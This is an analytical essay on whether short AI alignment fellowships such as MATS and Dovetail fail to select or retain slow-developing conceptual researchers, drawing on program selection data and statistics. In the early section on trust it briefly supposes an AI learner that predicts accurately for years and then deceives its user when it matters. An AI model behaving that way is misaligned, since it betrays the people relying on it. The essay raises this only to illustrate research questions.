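# Do short alignment programs miss conceptual researchers who develop slowly?

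## What does it mean to miss a slow-developing conceptual researcher?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training models and testing them. Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof, with little or no experimental feedback. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Shimi (2021) proposed separate names for the two parts and thought the applied part had by then far outgrown the conceptual one in people, publications and prestige.

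Most newcomers enter alignment research through short programs, mentored fellowships of roughly 8 to 12 weeks. That may be long enough to identify a good experimenter but not a good theorist, so some people who would have done important conceptual work may leave the field.

### Why early conceptual work is hard to judge

MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, gives a good example of a conceptual question on its theory track page: when should one boundedly rational learning process come to trust another? A boundedly rational process has limited time and memory, so it can't check everything the other one does. In practice, a person faces this question when deciding whether to rely on an AI system that knows more than they do.

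No experiment can settle this, because the researcher first has to decide what trust is. If she defines it as adopting the other party's predictions wherever they differ from her own, she may be able to prove a theorem about which learners deserve trust. But if her definition also admits a learner that predicts accurately for years and then deceives her when it matters, the theorem is correct but useless. The skill is noticing this early, which is different from being able to prove the theorem. MATS warns applicants that someone with excellent mathematics but no philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are interesting.

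Such work is hard to assess because reviewers have little evidence to judge it by. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that reviewers can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because they can never check the answer. His category is a bit narrower than the one used here, since he groups mathematics with the sciences that are easier to evaluate. A reviewer can check a proof, but that doesn't settle whether the theorem bears on alignment. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it. He thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating research in fields without such tests, like philosophy and futurism, although philosophers agree to a reasonable degree on which work is good even when they disagree on the answers.

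Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Their argument about using AI agents to do alignment research starts from human judgement. They separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photo has a bus in it. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, and they include deciding which research directions deserve effort in this group. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light. Because physicists could test the hypothesis, experiment and then special relativity led them to drop it.

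A beginner's first months in conceptual alignment research consist largely of choosing a direction. At week ten, a reviewer would most like to assess that choice, which is close to what reviewers assess worst. Carlsmith notes that several purely theoretical ideas about deceptive AI became testable as models improved, but later tests are little help to someone who has to decide this month whether a fellow should stay.

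### What a short program is

The MATS fellowship is a typical short program. According to its call for applications, the autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London, and paid fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The first application takes one or two hours, and further rounds of evaluation follow. Fellows join a stream, which is a mentor or mentoring team that ranks its own applicants. Fellows in the theory streams can usually expect about an hour a week alone with their mentor. One of those streams aims to settle on a topic by week 2, leaving eight weeks for the research.

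Fellows are supposed to produce a paper, technical report or other write-up by the end of the program. Those who pass a review may get a funded extension. MATS acknowledges that theory takes longer than experiment to produce results, and expects many theory fellows to keep refining theirs after the program ends.

### Four outcomes, and the trouble with one of them

A program can lose someone either when it picks its fellows or when it decides which of them to keep. Each decision has four possible outcomes.

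| | The person would do valuable research with support | The person would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Program admits or continues them** | True positive | False positive |
| **Program turns them away or does not continue them** | False negative | True negative |

Program staff can follow the people in the top row and eventually see how they did, so mistaken admissions come to light on their own. Mistakes are much harder to identify in the bottom row, because rejected applicants who would have flourished and those who would not have will both very often take jobs elsewhere, and their later careers don't show which were which. Staff learn of a mistaken rejection only if somebody goes looking or the person succeeds by another route. In that last case the program did make an error, but the field may have lost only a few months of the person's work. The serious false negative is someone who needed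 the support, didn't get it and gave up.

Calling someone a false negative is therefore a counterfactual claim that this person would have done valuable research if supported, and its truth depends on the kind of support. Imagine a mathematician who has nothing to show after ten weeks. With fourteen months of salary and an hour of a mentor's time each week, she would write an important paper, but with the salary alone she would spend those months on an approach that fails. The program missed her if the alternative on offer was the full fourteen months with a mentor, but not if it was a second ten-week term or a stipend alone. That mentoring would have taken about sixty mentor hours (the hours that experienced researchers can give to newcomers), compared with ten for an ordinary ten-week place.

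Support programs also differ in whom they accept. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, but it is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. One of its three tracks is for people moving over from neighbouring fields, and that track expressly excludes those who are new to research. A beginner who runs out of time in a ten-week program therefore can't simply transfer to the Residency.

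The number of false negatives also grows with the amount of support we imagine people receiving. With five years and a weekly tutorial, a great many bright graduates might produce something worthwhile. Saying that a program misses people is therefore informative only if we specify a level of support that somebody could realistically provide.

### Three groups that look alike at week ten

People who make this complaint about short programs tend to have one of three sorts of person in mind, and often slide between them.

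Late bloomers improve steadily but need more time, because they start far behind or have an unusually large amount to learn. This description fits the people MATS calls Connectors, conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment and may start new lines of research. In a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that the purest Connectors often have a long lead time, because they have to work through many different conceptual models before they can contribute. According to the interviewees, reading isn't enough, and Connectors also need a network of well-informed people to argue with. Late bloomers therefore need a longer trial with feedback throughout, which takes a lot of mentors' time.

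Some researchers who seem to develop slowly may only have started late. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth, an independent researcher, says he left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with the same background who already knew what they wanted would need just a few months. He spent part of that year finding the field, and a longer fellowship would not necessarily have shortened that search.

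Other researchers already have the skills they need but take a long time to reach a single insight. tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tells newcomers to stay with the fundamental questions for as long as it takes. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), in which the AI company Conjecture explains the thinking behind an incubator for new conceptual researchers, also allows for such people. It quotes the writer Nassim Taleb at length on people who work for years with no visible result until one event vindicates them, an event that Taleb says "may never come."

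Such a person needs money, time, little supervision and, above all, a while without review. A year-long trial with a progress check every ten weeks would probably fail them about as often as a ten-week program does, because they would have nothing to hand in at the first check or the second. The catch is the one in Taleb's last sentence. After eight months, the notes of someone close to an idea can look just like the notes of someone who will never have one.

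Idiosyncratic thinkers may not be slow. They can have a worked-out approach in week three that doesn't fit what the mentor is looking for. Conjecture complains that newcomers who get mentorship also pick up a way of seeing the problem, and then find it hard to explore a very different one. Wentworth attributes part of the difficulty to alignment researchers' lack of a shared framework, which means anyone with a new one must spend a great deal of effort explaining it before others can engage. tsvibt goes further and says that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that people who work on them should expect less funding and mentorship.

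More time with the same mentor would just prolong the mismatch here. An idiosyncratic thinker needs a different judge, either through a separate route into supported research, with its own judges or criteria, or through a grant from a funder with no stake in the mentor's agenda. Conjecture's incubator, Refine, selected partly for "weird and different ideas and frames" and replaced specialist mentors with a generalist. Yet it ran for only three months, about as long as the programs it was meant to improve on. Its organisers evidently thought the problem was who does the judging and that the length was fine.

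A "slow developer" is a person whose research ability becomes visible only after many months of work on the problem. The term covers late bloomers and people waiting on an insight, but it doesn't really cover idiosyncratic researchers, who only seem slow because others take so long to understand them. One person can be all three. People from any of these groups who reach week ten with a half-finished argument and no paper look much the same to a reviewer, and so does a fellow who isn't going to be good at this work.

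### How much one missed person could matter

Every selection process misses people. This is more worrying here if a few researchers produce most of the value, because losing one of them would then be a disaster.

There is decent evidence for this pattern elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a careers organisation's informal review of academic research, reports that the top 10% of people account for about a quarter of all output in many regular jobs, and for anywhere between a third and nearly all of outcomes such as scientific citations, income and startup profits. But these figures measure past results, and luck can produce the same distribution, as in a lottery where a few people win huge prizes although every ticket had the same chance. A selector needs to know how unequal people's *expected* future output is, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is usually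 less extreme. The review finds the clearest evidence of partly predictable differences in science, where early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. This counts slightly against the view that the best people can't be identified at the start.

None of these data come from alignment. The claim that a few people produce most of the value in conceptual alignment research is an assumption, and it will be difficult to test while researchers disagree about which work was valuable.

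If a few researchers would produce much of the value, a program's average loss is larger only if it misses those researchers at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose the best ten of 100 capable applicants would produce half of all the value. Each of those ten would then produce 5% of the total, and each of the other ninety about 0.6%. A program that misses ten of the hundred at random will on average miss one of the best and nine of the others, and lose 10% of the value, the same as if everyone were equally good. Concentration makes the loss more variable but doesn't change its average. The program loses over 14% if it misses two of the best ten and eight others, and under 6% if it misses none of the best.

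The harm from missing slow-developing researchers depends heavily on whether slow or strange beginnings are more common among the people who would contribute most. Conjecture rejects the picture of the lone genius. It reads the history of science as showing that many important discoveries came from many partial attempts from different angles. On that view, missing a researcher means losing an angle, which could be serious even if no single researcher is worth fifty others.

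### The two sides

Critics of short programs think they lose people the field needs, and want longer trials, more entry points or independent grants to catch them. A theorist may take ten weeks just to find the right question, and requiring a write-up by the end rewards safe topics. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, organisations said that three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* answers the objection that there is no time left for slow research by arguing that partial progress made now can guide AI-assisted research later.

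The other side accepts that programs miss people and thinks this is mostly the right tradeoff, given how few experienced researchers can mentor. yams and colleagues point out that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so a ten-week program does better to pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. They also found no shortage of conceptual candidates, since many aspiring Connectors were applying to programs and few organisations wanted to hire them. Some organisations in the 2025 interviews asked for even shorter trials, of about four weeks, so they could screen four to five times as many people.

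## At which steps do short programs filter people out?

Programs reject most people before any trial begins, so the debate over trial length concerns a small share of applicants. To see where programs reject the others, suppose a mathematics graduate applies to MATS for summer 2026. She has been reading about alignment for three months and, as a slow developer, would do valuable conceptual work after about eighteen.

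### Getting in

The general application, which MATS (2026) had shortened that year, took one to two hours. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked the research tracks that interested them. A large language model then removed anyone who clearly fell below a minimum standard. About nine in ten applicants passed, and our graduate probably would too, with a decent degree and a sensible account of why she cares about the problem.

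The next step filtered out a much larger share of applicants. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics, and about 60% of those applicants went no further. The formula MATS gives is for its empirical track, where research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplies the research part by 0.85 if the person's experience is adjacent to the streams they want, and by 0.6 if it is distant. A thesis in an unrelated branch of mathematics would therefore add 40% less to the research part of the score.

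Theory applicants didn't face that formula unless they also applied to the empirical track. But applicants get credit under any rubric only for what they have already put on paper, and after three months our graduate has almost nothing on alignment. Applications closed on 18 January for a program that began in June, so MATS would have judged her largely on what she could show five months before she started, a gap longer than the time she had spent on the subject.

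MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of fellows in three earlier cohorts with the ratings their mentors gave them during the program. Features such as education, coding-test scores and reviewers' marks explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The samples were small, at 55 to 67 people each, and included only people MATS had admitted, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have done. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

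Mentors also gave these ratings within about three months of meeting the fellow, which is early for judging slow developers. If MATS could predict the ratings perfectly, it would know who looks good by the end of a short program, and it would reject slow developers more reliably than it does now. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams almost never ranked people whom the language model had recommended rejecting, but this may only mean that the model and the mentors select for the same visible achievements.

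Applicants who passed the scoring applied to individual streams, and fewer than a quarter of them made any stream's ranked list. This is the first step where a mentor's own judgement decides the outcome, and applicants usually have to propose some research. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes the work done by one person who got into the autumn round. The second stage allowed about a week for tests and essays. The applicant spent 20 to 25 hours and wrote about 4,500 words answering nine streams' questions, and much of the time went on thinking up research proposals. Eight streams rejected the applicant, and the ninth made an offer after a 25-minute interview.

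That applicant had no experience in machine learning, so MATS does take people who are new to the field. But they had already written or co-written three research papers, one with a well-known mathematician. Our graduate has no such record. Her biggest gap at this step is the lack of her own research direction, which she may need another year to find.

She would also struggle to get references. MATS tells applicants that mentors look for evidence "that you can learn quickly", and advises them to publish blog posts and research to build a track record and strong references. In its selection data, MATS (2026) found that references from people at AI safety organisations were the type most closely associated with selection. A person who has studied alone for three months is unlikely to know anyone who could write such a reference.

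The theory streams vary a lot, though. MATS prefers theory applicants to have written work that mentors can read, and one stream's ideal fellow has "the ability to move fast". Another stream has no required qualifications and selects for very clear and curious thinking, which applicants can demonstrate in any way. Our graduate would have a real chance there if her application got that far.

Theory applicants to MATS might now reach the later stages more easily. For the round that starts in January 2027, they go straight from the first stage to choosing streams, while empirical applicants still take standardised assessments in between. However, the first stage has grown, and it takes a few hours and includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

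### Staying in

If a stream accepts her, she gets 12 weeks, two more than autumn fellows. MATS has traditionally asked for a research plan midway through the program, and fellows present at a symposium at the end. A slow developer may not have settled on a question by the midpoint, and by the symposium she may have a better question but still no result.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, a plan and a poster. Blinding protects unknown fellows from favouritism, but it also prevents reviewers from knowing how muddled a fellow was in week one, so only the mentor can report that she is improving quickly. MATS expects fellows to work with a lot of autonomy by this stage, so a fellow who develops slowly and still needs to argue through her ideas regularly with her mentor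 might not look ready.

The mentor's endorsement is probably not hard to get. MATS reported that mentors in its winter 2023–24 program rated their support for the average fellow continuing at 8.1 out of 10.

The milestone grades are a more doubtful measure. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' grades for research plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows, using a rank correlation, where 1 means both put the fellows in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlations for three successive cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades were also nearly uncorrelated with whether fellows later published. MATS acknowledges that the reviewers may be measuring something real that mentors don't rate, such as how far a project would reduce the risk from AI. Still, a weak plan looks like poor evidence that a fellow is weak, and if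 the decision depends heavily on the grade, a slow developer's chances are partly a matter of luck.

Most MATS fellows continue to the extension. MATS reports that about 75% did so in its recent programs, and that 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort did. It also gives a figure of roughly 80%, which counts only fellows who applied for the extension. If both percentages held for the same cohort, about 94 of every 100 fellows would apply, 75 would continue and 19 would be rejected.

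### What a longer trial could change

In summer 2026, about 94 of every 100 MATS applicants got no offer. At the refusal rate calculated above, roughly one more would be refused an extension. A longer trial could help that person, but not the 94 MATS never admitted.

This comparison slightly understates the case for longer trials. Someone who fails the extension review has already impressed a mentor, so she is much more likely to be capable than a random rejected applicant, and rejecting her is more likely to be a mistake. But even if programs got every extension decision right, they would still be choosing whom to admit based on a form, some essays and perhaps an interview.

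MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply, now runs three cohorts a year, and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Returning applicants also do better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them pass the early stages, although this may be partly because more promising people are more likely to reapply. A second or third attempt could work well for our graduate if she can keep studying alignment in the meantime, but if she takes a demanding job elsewhere, she will reapply with much the same record.

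One MATS stream puts a trial before its main decision. Ha (2025) of MATS announced a plan to give about 32 candidates a five-week online program in early 2026 and then take about eight of them for the 12-week summer program. The stream still had to pick the 32 from applications, but the trial gives about four times as many people a chance to show how they work as the summer program alone would.

There is some evidence that watching people work leads to different choices from scoring their applications. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, runs his own selection process alongside the central one. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found that 14 of his trainees had failed the central scoring for summer 2026, but eight of them still made a stream's ranked list, despite scoring well below the cutoff. The list may have been Nanda's own, however,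 in which case the result shows only that his judgments differed from the central scores, not which were right. These trainees were also applying for empirical rather than conceptual work.

### Ten weeks of agent foundations

The most useful estimate of how long a newcomer needs comes from Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they model the world. Dovetail estimated that people take about six weeks to learn enough of the concepts to get a sense of how they relate to the research problems, which left about four weeks for research in its ten-week 2026 fellowship. It acknowledged that big results in its area seem to take longer than ten weeks, but asked fellows for a write-up anyway as a matter of good practice. The fellowship was also open to people working half-time, who would presumably have very little time left for research.

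Finding the right definitions also takes time, since many of Dovetail's ideas start out as what it calls "pre-mathematical". A fellow who discovers in week eight that her definition is wrong may have made good progress, but that progress will be hard to present on a poster.

Dovetail would expect a newcomer to agent foundations to need six weeks to understand how the ideas fit together, but in MATS she would have to hand in a research plan about a week earlier, at the midpoint of the ten-week program. Many MATS fellows arrive with more background, but those who don't are more likely to be the slow-developing researchers that short programs are said to miss.

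Dovetail chose its fellows in a way that suits slow developers better than a scoring system does. Applicants filled in a form, had a 20-minute conversation, and then had an hour-long interview in which they and the staff came up with possible projects. Dovetail then paid them £200 to spend 6 to 10 hours reading and writing a more detailed proposal. It considered anyone from keen undergraduates to postdocs, as long as they lived in the UK and could start research at the level of graduate mathematics. It didn't expect them to know any agent foundations.

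Our graduate could do well here, because she would have help finding a project and could show how she thinks over several hours. The proposal still comes before the six weeks of learning, so it's better evidence of how she reasons than of whether she can pick a good direction. This selection process also requires at least 80 minutes of conversation per finalist, which is manageable for a group of roughly four to six people but would be a serious burden for a program with hundreds of finalists.

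### Other programs that take theorists

Principles of Intelligence brings researchers from other fields into AI safety and still runs its fellowship under its former name, PIBBSS. PIBBSS (2026) announced a winter round in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Iliad (2026), an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, opened three extra cohorts starting between October and December. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* was mainly for empirical work on preventing large-scale future suffering, but it was also open to a few conceptual projects.

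| Program | Length | How it chooses people | Whom it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 or 12 weeks | General form, central review, ranking by streams | A wide range, including undergraduates |
| Dovetail | 10 weeks | Two interviews and a paid proposal | People ready for graduate-level mathematics |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | CV, statement of 600–800 words, then interview rounds | Mainly PhD and postdoctoral researchers |
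| Iliad | 11 or 14 weeks | A form that takes about 10 minutes to start with | People with strong mathematics |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 8 weeks | Short form, written questions, paid 8-hour test, interview | No formal qualifications required |

None of these is much longer than MATS, and two of Iliad's cohorts last 14 weeks only if a possible two-week holiday is counted. Dovetail offered an extension if it could find the money. PIBBSS and Iliad don't mention one in their announcements.

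The programs differ more in what applicants need at the start. PIBBSS applicants don't need a project, because the interviewers help them develop one and find a mentor. This suits an experienced philosopher or biologist who has never worked on alignment, but our graduate would probably be rejected for lack of research experience. Iliad selects on "estimated mathematical strength", so she might get in on her mathematics alone. That criterion would do little to help someone whose main strength is noticing that a theorem rests on the wrong definition. A slow developer's chances therefore depend a lot on which of her abilities are slow to appear.

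### Safe projects

Some of the filtering happens when fellows choose their projects, without anyone rejecting them. A fellow who expects a review at week ten has a reason to choose a project that will look finished by then.

Suppose she can either extend a known theorem, with a 90% chance of a presentable result, or look for a better definition of trust, with a 10% chance. If a good definition would be worth twenty times as much as the extended theorem, looking for one has more than twice the expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). But if she needs something presentable to win another year of funding, she'll sensibly choose the theorem. Her mentor might be happy for her to spend the whole summer thinking, but her career would still be at stake. The organisers of AFFINE, another training program, also complain about the pressure for output within months.

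If she extends the theorem competently, MATS may well continue her and count her as a success. She got the support, so she isn't a false negative in the usual sense, but the field has still lost the conceptual work she might have done. Nobody, possibly including her, knows whether she would have been good at it.

Fellows who already have both a safe project and a risky question in mind seem to worry too much. They can do the safe project first and save the risky question for the extension, which about three in four fellows reach and which makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. This argument is less convincing for someone who would have needed the first ten weeks to find the risky question.

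Programs can also lower the pressure by saying clearly what they expect. The Center on Long-Term Risk tells applicants that the main purpose for many fellows is to learn and assess their fit, rather than to produce valuable research immediately. Dovetail's frankness about big results probably helps too. It's hard to know how much difference this makes, because there is no record of the risky ideas that fellows drop early on.

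### People who never apply

The last group to lose out is people who never apply, and they don't appear in any program's figures. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that some people won't apply because they wrongly think they are a poor fit, and believes this is often due to underconfidence. Some people do misjudge their chances. MATS says that several past fellows applied without strong expectations and got in, and the autumn applicant who was rejected by eight streams had also thought an offer unlikely. But these people all applied, so their cases don't show how many others with the same doubts stayed away.

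Slow developers may be especially likely to rule themselves out. Someone who knows she takes months to understand a subject could read that mentors want evidence of fast learning and reasonably conclude that they don't want her. An idiosyncratic thinker might find no stream that fits her approach and decide not to apply. MATS considers it good that some very capable people decide the program isn't for them. When they are right, this saves time for them and for the mentors who would have read their applications.

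Applying is quick. Iliad's form takes about ten minutes, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's can take as little as five. Accepting an offer is much harder. The autumn applicant had a few days to decide, and gave up a place on a master's course in machine learning for a ten-week fellowship. That's a reasonable risk for someone who expects to impress a mentor by December. Someone who expects to need a year might prefer to keep the master's place, and the programs wouldn't know they had lost her.

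## How many capable people are turned away?

Nobody knows how many capable applicants short programs reject, because programs rarely find out what became of the people they turned down.

### Why the rate is unknown

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail decisions. A judge tries to release only defendants who will come back for their court date. The court finds out if a released defendant doesn't come back, but it never finds out whether a detained defendant would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the people they refused a loan would have repaid it.

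A program can turn away more capable people if it adjusts its selection criteria using its own records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a toy case in which a decision-maker refits a rule using only the people it accepted. All of them confirm the rule, so the refitted rule moves to the most extreme setting available. Something similar could happen in an alignment program that admitted mostly people with publications. Many of them would do well, so publications would look like a good sign, but the program would never learn how rejected applicants without publications would have done.

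MATS checked how well its central scoring of applications for summer 2026 predicted which applicants streams would rank. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, if you take one empirical applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked one has the higher score about 82% of the time (guessing would get 50%). Among applicants who reached stream review, the figure drops to 68%. MATS attributes much of the higher figure to the screen itself, since streams couldn't rank people whom the score had already removed. MATS reports that streams ranked none of the 892 empirical applicants who failed the scoring and had no special way around it.

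The agreement between streams and the language model, mentioned in the previous section, is no better evidence that the rejections were right. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* includes the stream of Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. The model recommended 49 applicants for his stream and advised against 11, and all 13 people he ranked were among the 49. The agreement would look the same if he and the model had both overlooked the best conceptual thinker in the pool.

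### The MATS figures

These figures come from a website of 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help MATS design its autumn round. The site lists no author, and MATS doesn't seem to have published the analyses as a formal report. They are the most detailed data available on how an alignment program selects people, but some of the text contradicts the tables next to it, so they are best read as working notes.

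MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts for summer 2026:

| | All applicants | Applicants who chose theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 75 |
| Offered a place | 126 | 36 |

About 5% of theory applicants got an offer, close to the rate for everyone. But applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS counts them under each one. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 19 had not, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers must have chosen both. Some of them probably went to empirical streams, which means the number of places for conceptual work may have been well below 36.

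These counts don't show how many of the other 651 theory applicants were capable. The closest the site comes to counting misses is a table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which covers 575 empirical applicants who reached stream review. The page suggests rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the central score, on the grounds that none of them had a real chance. The table seems to contradict this. Streams ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next and 30% in the one after that. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the roughly 130 people whom streams ranked, or a quarter. Some of the low scorers had probably reached the streams by special routes, but mentors still wanted them.

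Nobody yet knows whether those 32 will do good research. For earlier cohorts, the closest evidence is mentors' ratings of their fellows. As the previous section reported, application features explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in three cohorts. (The accompanying text gives a figure under 25% for every cohort, which is one of the contradictions.) These figures are probably too high, because a statistical model with several features will always fit a small group partly by chance. The model for the first cohort appears to have used about five features. Five columns of random numbers would on average explain about 9% of the variation among its 57 fellows, so the 8% is no better than chance. The standard correction for this lowers the other two figures to about 23% and 12%.

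However, these percentages may understate how well applications separate strong applicants from weak ones, because everyone in these samples had already passed selection and so differed less from each other than applicants do. For example, if a program admits only people with doctorates, having a doctorate can't predict which of its fellows will do well, even if it matters a lot among applicants.

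MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on a standard programming test predicted fairly well who got in, but were almost unrelated to how mentors later rated those admitted. MATS may have been rejecting good researchers for being mediocre programmers, but this result doesn't establish that, because people who got in despite poor scores presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real advantage from coding skill. To find out, MATS would have had to admit some people with poor scores and no unusual strengths to compensate.

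A bigger problem for this question is that mentors gave the ratings after only weeks of work, so even a perfect forecast of them would be no evidence about who does valuable conceptual work in year three.

The ratings may not measure separate qualities. Mentors scored fellows on four, including skill in the field and execution of research, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. A fellow who asks unusually good questions but executes slowly could get a middling score for both.

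MATS said in its *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that a fellow's impact is hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program. Its publication records suggest that even a year can be too short, and conceptual work probably takes longer still. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found a recorded publication for 12 of 87 fellows about six months after the program, compared with 26 of 42 in a cohort about two years after it.

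### An invented example

Nobody has measured how many capable people these programs turn away, so this example shows what different assumptions would imply. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them would do valuable conceptual research with a realistic amount of support. Of these, 8 develop quickly and 12 slowly. The program's screening is good at identifying the fast ones and fairly poor at identifying the slow ones, though still better than chance.

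| | Applicants | Share who pass | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and fast | 8 | 70% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Capable and slow | 12 | 25% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 8% | 78.4 | 901.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 87.0 | 913.0 |

The screen misses 11.4 of the 20 capable applicants, or 57%. It rejects 913 people in total, so only about 1 rejected applicant in 80 is a miss. A critic can therefore be right that the program loses most of the capable applicants, even though its manager is also right that almost all of her rejections were correct.

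The screen isn't useless either. About 1 in 10 of the people it passes is capable, compared with 1 in 50 of all applicants.

A screen can miss a large share of capable people, and a second look at its rejections can still have a low yield, because capable people are rare. Even if the screen rejected all 20 of them, they would make up only about 2% of the rejections. Suppose the program gives all 913 rejected people a different test, which passes half of the capable ones and 8% of the rest. It would recover about 6 capable people, a large addition to the 8.6 the program already had. It would also pass 72 others, so a mentor would have to work out which 6 of the 78 were capable. That could take months of the mentor's attention for each person, even though the test is quite good.

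The share of applicants who are capable is also the number we know least about. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 applicants are capable, with the same mix of fast and slow developers, and the screen works as before. It still misses 57% of them, but that is now 34 people out of 899 rejections, or about 1 in 26. The yield from a second look depends heavily on how many applicants are capable, and the miss rate doesn't, so an accurate estimate of the miss rate wouldn't settle whether a second look is worth the effort.

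MATS streams didn't rank 612 of the summer 2026 theory applicants. If 1 in 80 of them were capable, the streams would have missed about 8 capable people. At 1 in 26, they would have missed about 23. These figures illustrate the scale and aren't estimates, but both look plausible. A program might reasonably ignore 8 misses and worry about 23.

### What happened to people who looked unpromising

There is a little evidence that doesn't depend on who got into a program. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), by the researcher LawrenceC, describes an exercise in which an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated to work on AI safety. The senior researcher recalled how promising each person had seemed at the time, on a ten-point scale, and then rated how promising each one looked now.

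The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, but individual ratings moved in both directions, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Most ratings fell between 5 and 8, so a shift of that size could take someone from the middle of the group to near the top. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A program that admitted only the researcher's initial favourites would have missed at least one of them, and probably both.

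This is weak evidence for a high miss rate. The senior researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory years later and didn't take the numbers too seriously. Those ratings were also based on meetings, which provide less information than a 25-hour application. Still, this is one of the few checks that include people no program had selected. Its result is what you'd expect if first impressions are good on average but bad at finding the very best.

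LawrenceC also collected established researchers' stories of being rejected. An organiser at a 2015 workshop told him that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute. Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center when he wrote, described two occasions when a manager chose not to keep working with her. These stories show that selectors make mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how often, because we hear them only from people who kept going. LawrenceC had also spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program rejected them. People like these matter most for the miss rate, but nobody knows how they would have done.

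Barnes later had to make such decisions herself, and she remained very uncertain about them even after extended work trials. She usually wanted to know how fast someone was improving, which she found harder to assess than their current skill. Good follow-up data would also have to distinguish rate of improvement from current skill.

### How to measure it

The simplest way for a program to learn how many capable people it turned away is to look at what rejected applicants did later. Perhaps three to five years after an application round, the program would ask people who don't know who got in to judge every applicant's research. Much of the information is public, so mentors needn't spend any time on this until the judging.

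A follow-up of rejected applicants would find only the capable people who succeeded anyway. In the example with 20 capable applicants, suppose a third of the 11.4 who were missed find another way into the field. The program would discover about 4 mistaken rejections among 913 people, and the other 7 or so would look like correct rejections. The count would be a minimum, and it would leave out the most serious losses, the capable people who never entered the field.

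Admitting some people by lottery would help a program estimate how many capable applicants it turns away. The program would choose applicants close to the cutoff, admit half of them at random, and follow both halves. Because chance decides who gets a place, any large difference that later appears between the groups is probably due to the program. If the admitted half produces much more good research, the program has been turning away people who would have done good research with its help.

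The lottery would need many applicants to give a clear result. Suppose 10% of people near the cutoff would do valuable research if admitted and 5% would do it if turned away. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a program would need to admit about 430 people by lottery and turn away as many. MATS made offers to 36 theory applicants in summer 2026. At that rate, filling the admitted group would take 12 cohorts, or four years at three cohorts a year, even if MATS gave every theory place to the lottery.

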